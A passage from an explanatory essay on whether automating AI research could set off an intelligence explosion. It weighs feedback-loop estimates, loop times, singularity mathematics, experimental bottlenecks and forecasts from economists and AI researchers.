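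The American record also gives an upper limit on the loop strength. Research effort grew by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in technology. Even if better technology had caused all of that increase, the loop strength would have been only about 0.5. Some of the increase had other causes, such as population growth, so the true figure was lower.

The target for chips looks much easier to meet, at 15 per cent more research effort for each doubling of transistor density, but this would have to come on top of any help researchers already got from better tools. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers without adjusting for their equipment, so their β already includes that help.

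β and *a* also have to use the same measure of technology. If the usefulness of chips grows at a tenth of the rate of transistor density, measuring technology by usefulness instead of density raises β from 0.2 to about 1.9, but it raises *a* by the same factor, so the test result doesn't change. Combining β for chips with *a* for the whole economy can make almost any loop appear to run away.

### When the researchers are software

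A new human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allow. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and technology means the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So *a* is one, and the test becomes whether λ is greater than β.

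In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and co-authors get the same result for a second case, in which better training methods produce more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. They assume here that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

Even with copying, the loop would fade if progress in AI became harder as quickly as it does in the whole economy, where β is 3.1. Economists therefore try to estimate *r*, the ratio λ ÷ β for AI software. This is the number of times efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. The loop runs away if *r* is above one.

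Automation would also sharply increase research effort at the start, whatever the value of *r*. Chan and his co-authors estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, or from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current systems. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Research would speed up sharply, but if *r* were below one, the pace would then decline.

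Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered both stages in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. As Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains, they compared the pace of software progress in several areas of AI and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which means that *r* is probably above one. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4 and sets it beside later estimates and one earlier one, by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

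| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
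| Tadepalli (2026) | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. Chan and his co-authors average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, rather than getting in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, the loop would be just below the threshold. The data constrain the ratio *r* better than either λ or β alone, so the high λ is a reason for caution about the forecast pace more than about *r*.

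Growth in computing is a more serious problem, because all these estimates come from years when researchers also had more and more chips. Hans Gundlach and co-authors, whose work Tadepalli uses, retrained older AI designs with and without later improvements. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If only that factor of 2.6 counted, *r* would be about 0.1.

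That is probably too pessimistic for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more computing. With no new chips, they would have reason to look for different improvements, though nobody knows how many they would find.

The test also changes if AI does only part of the research. If machines and people can replace each other and AI supplies a share *s* of the total effort, 1 per cent better software raises the total by *s* per cent, and the loop runs away only if *r* × *s* is above one. AI would have to supply more than about 83 per cent of the effort if *r* is 1.2, or about 53 per cent if *r* is 1.9. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. If that were its share of effective effort, *r* would have to be above about 3.8 for the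 loop to run away, which is close to the top of Eth and Davidson's range.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop as it works now, without assuming full automation. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

- **Return to research:** how much a 1 per cent increase in research effort improves algorithms over the long run. They estimate that both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs triple each year, so the return is about 1 per cent.
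- **Capabilities gained:** a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. This comes from the effect of extra training computing, which they assume works like better algorithms.
- **Research effort gained:** how much each extra point on the index increases research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 0.065 points have to produce at least 1 per cent more research effort, so a full point has to produce at least 15 per cent more. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

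To see how near the threshold is, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

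Even 9 per cent per point is probably too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported and refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Labour is also only one part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineers' work raises total research effort by less than fourfold. If the true gain was twofold, each point corresponded to about 4 per cent.

However, 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. If the first eight points raised productivity by 30 per cent and the next eight tripled it, the total gain would still be nearly fourfold. But each of the last eight points would be worth about 14 per cent, almost enough to reach the threshold.

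The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. If we keep their other numbers, that rate lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. At 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small models, the threshold would be about 42 per cent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

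Another method, based on spending, suggests the loop is well below the threshold. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that one index point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Even at 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before a point was worth 15 per cent more research. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low, but no company publishes it.

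They also lack figures for how much computing has been used to train models since 2024 and how much of it goes to experiments. They would like AI companies to run a randomised trial measuring how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. Their calibration leaves out revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and would strengthen the loop.

### More researchers or better ones

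When *a* is one, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. Tadepalli rejects this, comparing it to expecting a crowd of first-year students to replace an outstanding researcher. In Tadepalli's alternative model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing. AI can do some of them, but extra copies do not help with the rest.

This limits total research even if AI labour is free and unlimited. If AI can do half the tasks, people move to the other half, and total research can rise about sixfold on Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another. If no task can make up for another, total research can only double. The limit rises only if AI learns new tasks.

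The loop therefore requires each doubling of research effort to at least double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling. Tadepalli uses the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance to estimate the effect on labour supply, and METR's time horizon to estimate the effect on the ceiling. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people.

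| Return to research | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI labour | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Ceiling set by human-only tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The supply of AI labour was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more reliable result. On these figures, AI is learning new tasks fast enough and the number of copies is the tighter limit, although the objection that weak researchers do not add up to a strong one is right in principle.

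That conclusion depends heavily on METR's tasks. The calculation uses 96 of them, all with clear instructions, while real research involves more work that isn't clearly specified. The model also treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing more of it, so the original objection still applies within each task. It leaves out the possibility of AI that judges which research to pursue better than any human, which could speed up the loop, and any limit on computing power for experiments, which could slow it down.

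Tadepalli's results differ from those of Cunningham and colleagues partly because Tadepalli calculates where the loop is heading as AI takes over more tasks, while Cunningham's group calculates how strong it is today. A loop that is below the threshold now could cross it later.

### A loop that stays narrow

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, which means a self-sustaining loop in AI research can exist without ever reaching the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities, which produce economic value, accelerate only if the benefit they get from better algorithms does not fall too quickly. Suppose the loop strength is 1.3, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If the elasticity of broad capabilities to algorithmic efficiency falls by 0.5 per cent with every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the relevant total is 1.3 − 0.5, or 0.8, and broad capabilities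 do not accelerate. This could happen if AI had surpassed people at improving algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them at other work.

The evidence so far fits this pattern. AI has solved famous mathematical problems and writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Yet in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Slow adoption could also explain the gap between what AI has achieved and its reported effect on firms. A narrow loop could still spread beyond its field, for instance by discovering algorithms that learn new kinds of work from very little data.

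### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of progress in technology generally in less than ten years, starting soon after AI can match human researchers. They account for both kinds of diminishing returns, setting λ to 0.75 for duplicated work and β to 2.4 for ideas getting harder to find.

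With those values, making technology grow ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort. The difficulty of finding new ideas then rises ten times as fast too, so effort has to keep growing by 40 per cent a year to maintain the pace, compared with about 4 per cent now. By the end of the decade, effort must be about 600 times today's level.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, as computing doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Over ten years it grows ten-million-fold, enough in their model for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate. To allow for laboratories and equipment growing more slowly than AI, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which the scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

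This scenario assumes no self-sustaining feedback in AI software. Research effort grows because companies keep adding chips and improving algorithms. A very large acceleration is therefore possible even with a loop strength below one, as long as something outside the loop keeps supplying research effort.

The weak point is the assumption that λ stays at 0.75 while research effort grows ten-million-fold. Economists have tested such equations only where effort grew by a few per cent a year. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase would then raise technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that their case is no longer clear once that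 difficulty is included.

They also define progress generously. They average across fields, so huge advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could amount to a century of progress even if medicine made none. They expect AI to help experimental fields too, by designing better experiments and reusing old data. The cheap genetic medicine and carbon capture in the 2025 story would require those fields to speed up as well.

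### The case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind assume far too much growth. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) addresses the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most defenders of the claim therefore propose growth that is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

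Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, and this is a feature of the problems, so using AI researchers will not remove it.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits.
5. Intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing behind it.

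For the last point, he cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and modelling of oil reserves.

Thorstad also examines opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers held that a designer's skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion to its intelligence. He pointed to the small difference in ability between Turing and an average person, and the large difference in what they designed. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet could not have designed a computer. This reply is strong because one observation cannot show that a relationship lasts.

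Thorstad's answer to Bostrom is similar. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to improve, and that an AI trained on a small database could learn much more from the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both plausible but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue for long.

His second reason, that ideas are getting harder to find, shows only that β is above zero. For the loop to fade, β must be greater than λ × *a*. One of his main examples is the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, but chips have the lowest β in the table above. If better chips automatically created proportionally more chip researchers, that loop would run away.

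Whether performance seems to grow exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. A steady rise in chess ratings, for example, is also exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, has doubled every four to seven months and is a candidate. This only partly answers Thorstad, because Tadepalli attributes less than half of the increase to better software and the rest to more computing.

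Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires much more research labour, but not minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a mouse's. Those who accept Roodman's reading of economic history could add that growth has accelerated before, though the early data are too poor to make this strong evidence.

Thorstad's case is most convincing against growth that continues without limit, and the supporters largely agree with him about this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and his co-authors accept that *r* must eventually fall below one, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. They do not know how much progress is possible before then, but even ten doublings would make AI software about a thousand times better.

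### Forecasts in November 2026

Forecasters with access to much of the same evidence still disagree. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

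Ege Erdil, who led the chess study with an *r* of 0.83, expects a longer wait than the AI Futures Project does. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The forecasts describe slightly different events, but the gap is real, since the project's lowest figure is well above Erdil's even though it allows one year less time.

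Earlier forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues collect also vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with outstanding records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

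The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI currently speeds up work at one laboratory. The strength of the feedback loop depends instead on how much more AI helps each time it improves, so a laboratory could work twice as fast with AI and still have a loop that weakens over time.

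## How long each turn of the loop takes

Loop strength measures how much one improvement contributes to the next, but not how long that contribution takes. A supplement that turned children into better scientists could be part of a strong loop and still not benefit science for 25 years. The loop time is how long one full turn takes. Ord calls it the generation time and argues that it matters more than the size of the gains for how explosive the feedback can become.

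### Turns instead of smooth growth

The Jones equation treats progress as smooth, so each improvement starts to help as soon as somebody makes it. Real feedback comes in turns, and each turn takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough, but it can fail badly for AI research, where a turn can last months or years.

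Suppose a system starts with an ability of 2, and each turn adds the square of its current ability. Its ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. If the same growth happens continuously, ability becomes infinite halfway through the first turn, before the turn-based system has improved at all.

If each turn of the loop takes a fixed time, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time (a finite-time singularity), however large the gains are, because only a finite number of turns fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Kremer's population model treats growth as continuous and reaches infinity after about 191 years. Children take about 20 years to grow up, so no real population could have followed the model to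 that point, even if families had stayed large.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for AI research. They use the Jones equation with the average λ and β that Chan and his co-authors took from earlier estimates, and an initial pace equivalent to doubling software quality every 4.5 months. If improvements help at once, quality becomes infinite after about 17 months. If each improvement takes three months to reach the AI researchers, quality never becomes infinite, but in the long run the total gain still squares about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold gain becomes a 10,000-fold one. The proof assumes that every gain in research labour is delayed, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

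### When infinity is possible

The best-known route to a singularity starts from Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, there have been infinitely many doublings. Ord credits this example to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) also credits Solomonoff with the argument, but quotes the shrinking series from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did not think the series was realistic. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said nothing justified continuing the doublings for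 ever.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out the original model, which is smooth and includes a budget. Computing costs halve every four years at first, and the pace of improvement rises in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. A steady budget buys more artificial ones as prices fall. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff took these infinities as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the second case.

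Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirements for feedback that works in turns. A singularity occurs if, and only if, both of these are true:

- The loop times add up to a finite total, however many turns there are.
- The gains add up without limit.

If the loop times have no finite total, only finitely many turns are complete by any given date, however large the gain from each turn. Ability also stays below a fixed level, even after infinitely many turns, if the gains have a finite total. But each gain can be small if the turns shorten fast enough. Chalmers, for instance, imagines that each doubling of speed also makes the machines 10 per cent more intelligent, and both speed and intelligence become infinite within the same four years. Vinge's claim that each new generation would arrive on a shorter time scale is therefore essential to a singularity, and it needs separate evidence.

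A singularity does not require the researchers' speed to double at every turn. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that one still occurs if computing power grows with the square of accumulated knowledge, but not if it grows only in proportion. In the two-year example, if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the turns take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and total about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total has no limit. A thousand turns then take about 15 years and a million about 29, so speed grows exponentially with time.

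Two of Ord's examples show that the boundary between growth with a singularity and growth without one is very sharp. In both, the first turn takes a year and ability starts at 1. In the first example, turn *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Ability passes 2,000 in under two years, but there is no singularity. In the second, turn *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to ability. This process has a singularity after about 100 years, but ability is only about 70 after 50 years. Whether growth has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime.

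### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Building and installing a new generation of chips always takes some time. If a doubling in the two-year example can never take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that there are four a year, so speed multiplies by 16 every year. This is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. After ten years, computers are about 500 million times as fast as at the start. Without the minimum, their speed would have become infinite after four years.

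That result assumes the same percentage gain at every turn. If each turn adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear once the loop time stops falling. If the percentage gain keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but still has no singularity.

In Ord's example of the last case, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in a year and 80 million-fold in two. But growth is still finite in the hundredth month, at 1,000 per cent, an elevenfold rise.

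In smooth equations with a constant loop strength, any strength above one leads to a singularity, so this middle category does not appear. Other smooth equations allow it, but only within a narrow range. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found an equation that gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord shows that the category is much larger when feedback works in turns. He regards it as the default when gains rise more than proportionally with ability but loop times cannot fall to zero.

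### Real loop times

Measured loop times are scarce. The human and medical figures below are rough general estimates, and Ord gives his only as orders of magnitude.

| Step | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raising and training a scientist | 25 to 30 years | Typical years from birth to a doctorate |
| Embryo selection | About a year longer | The same, plus fertility treatment and pregnancy |
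| Getting a new drug approved | 10 to 15 years | Common estimate, from discovery to approval |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment | Decades | Ord |
| Training a large AI model | Up to 3 months or more | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* |
| Revising the software tools around an AI agent | Seconds | Ord |

A turn is complete only when an improvement has helped to produce the next one, so most of these times are too short. After a drug is approved, for example, researchers still have to take it and discover something they would otherwise have missed. Even with repeated embryo selection in the laboratory, the children born at the end would take decades to become researchers.

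Now suppose that every turn yields the same 10 per cent gain and nothing else changes:

| Loop time | Turns in 30 years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, as for a new generation of scientists | 1 | 10% |
| 10 years, as for a fast drug programme | 3 | 33% |
| 3 months, as for a training run | 120 | About 93,000-fold |

The cheap genetic medicine in the 2025 story could have gone through at most one turn of the loop between 2003 and 2025, while training runs could have gone through nearly 90. But speed does not make up for steadily shrinking gains. If each gain were 5 per cent smaller than the one before (10 per cent, then 9.5, then about 9), 120 turns would give only a sevenfold improvement.

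The fastest loop in the list probably fades in this way. An agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, accounts for only a small part of the agent's research ability. Ord expects that an agent rewriting its own scaffold would make some progress and then stall unless the model inside also improved. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it matters because if a loop that takes seconds did not stall, the months spent on training would limit progress much less.

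Developers may also be able to shorten the training step by continuing to improve a model after its initial training instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests both, but Chan and his co-authors do not know the limits of either approach.

### Phases and ceilings

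Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, each turn of the loop takes less time and the growth rate rises. When the loop time reaches its minimum, growth becomes steadily exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off.

For example, suppose each turn improves AI by 30 per cent. The first turn takes 12 months, and each later turn takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Growth starts at 30 per cent a year and accelerates for about nine years, by which time AI is about 540 times as capable as at the start. After that, its capability grows 23-fold each year. Without the minimum, it would reach a singularity after exactly ten years.

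Several limits could end the fast phase. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Long before that point, AI might reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or lack training data for skills that people seldom write down. A system could also become too complex to keep improving. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end in something close to perfect intelligence.

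A measure can become infinite without any of this happening. For example, the average time between failures would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite for a system that did routine computer work flawlessly but was still bad at learning new skills.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that self-improving AI probably would not set off an intelligence explosion. He does not find this very reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, along with many of the same dangers as an intelligence explosion.

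### Why a short record cannot settle it

In the 30 per cent example, the processes with and without a one-month minimum are identical for about nine years. An observer could not tell them apart by analysing those years, because a singularity depends on all the turns still to come. Ord therefore treats measurements over a limited period as only limited evidence, unless there are strong grounds for assuming a particular form of equation.

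Telling accelerating growth from steady growth is easier, but even that can take most of the available time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error. They used their model without a delay and assumed that the observer knows the initial pace and how strongly it would accelerate.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time to see them | Average time left before the singularity |
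|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Progress in many small steps gives more warning because chance variation in their timing averages out sooner. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and real observers would do worse. Observers who did not know the initial pace would probably need about 60 per cent more improvements, though this has not yet been proved. Real observers also see papers and model releases rather than a complete, dated list of useful ideas.

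A short doubling time does not prove that the loop time is short. A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. So we cannot infer how long a turn takes, or whether turns are getting shorter, from the doubling of METR's time horizon every few months. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their loop times, both for initial training and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

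## Slow steps that hold back the rest

One turn of the loop contains many steps, and better AI speeds up only some of them. Suppose a research project takes 90 weeks of reading, calculating and writing code, plus 10 weeks for an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI makes the first 90 weeks instant, the project takes 10 weeks instead of 100. That is ten times as fast, but no further improvement in AI's thinking can shorten it. The experiment is now the bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the whole project because it cannot speed up as much as the others.

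| Speed of the thinking | Length of the project | Overall speed | Gain from making the thinking another 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 weeks | 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 19 weeks | 5.3 times | 0.47% |
| 100 times | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 times | 0.08% |
| Instant | 10 weeks | 10 times | None |

The last column is an elasticity. As the thinking gets faster, this elasticity falls, and loop strength falls with it. If the other links together multiplied the elasticity by 1.5, and technology had no other effect on progress, loop strength would start at 1.35 and drop below one once the thinking was 4.5 times as fast. The loop would then fade even if ideas were no harder to find than before.

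Meanwhile, shortening the slow step becomes more worthwhile. Halving the length of the experiment would have saved 5 per cent of the original project's time, but once the thinking is instant, it doubles the project's speed.

The tenfold limit applies to the time one project takes. A team with enough laboratories could run hundreds of projects at once, though any project that builds on another's result would still have to wait for it. The limit holds only if extra thinking cannot replace the experiment.

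### When one task can replace another

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. It is zero for left and right shoes, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they become cheap. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if the elasticity is above one, but only up to a point if it is below one.

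Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, analysis and experiments, and the number of experiments stays fixed. The table shows how output changes as the amount of analysis rises.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the analysis | 100 times | Unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
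| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy. They argue that if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however good we become at the rest.

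In their model of research, people move to the tasks that machines cannot do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and unlimited machine labour, automating half the tasks multiplies research effort by four, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by 100. These are one-time gains, after which effort grows only as fast as the number of human researchers unless machines keep taking over tasks. If machines took over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, effort would grow by about 11 per cent a year with no new researchers.

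Runaway growth is possible in this model if machines do every task, or if they do a large enough share of them and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. So a forecaster who assumes that tasks are good substitutes for one another has assumed away most of the bottleneck.

Full automation might not be enough either. Aghion and colleagues point out that the fastest computer of 2016 did more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as the British code-breaking machine Colossus in 1943. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and physics limits how much of their heat they can turn into work, even if intelligent machines design them. Aghion and colleagues also note that economic growth did not speed up as computing improved so much, which is what we would expect if other tasks were holding growth back.

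### Weak links and the path of growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to quantify this argument for the American economy. They call the scarce tasks weak links and set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output. They calculate that making software infinitely productive would raise output by about 1 per cent, or 2 per cent if the elasticity were 0.5.

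A more extreme case covers all the thinking work that people could do remotely at a computer, estimated at a third of the economy. Making this work infinitely productive raises output by just under a fifth. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of moving the people who used to do this work into the remaining tasks.

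In their forecasts, automation spreads over time. Machines help produce ideas, and ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent and reaches 9.6 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

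In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links delay an explosion in growth but do not always prevent one. With a constant population, growth can explode only if a measure of feedback exceeds one. This measure is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast case. Even in the fast case, the explosion takes about 40 years, because growth stays finite until machines have taken over the last essential tasks.

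The paper's historical analysis suggests that American business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since 1950 if firms had automated no new tasks after that date. This analysis is useful but uncertain, because it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated each year, a step the paper describes as heroic. The paper is also a draft, and its numbers may change.

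Critics object mainly to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, predicts much earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

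The critics have some evidence that automation could speed up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses had automated 72 per cent of tasks in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year. In their fast case, that share starts out shrinking by 4 per cent a year. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude led rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, and at that pace the share it didn't lead would halve in a year. But this is one company and one kind of work, and people still supervised what Claude did. The last tasks may also be much harder to automate than the first.

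### Experiments and clinical trials

In medicine, testing already takes much longer than some kinds of design. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after trials in which researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Designing the vaccine instantly would have brought authorisation forward by only a few days.

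Official schedules can add to the wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that regulators must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

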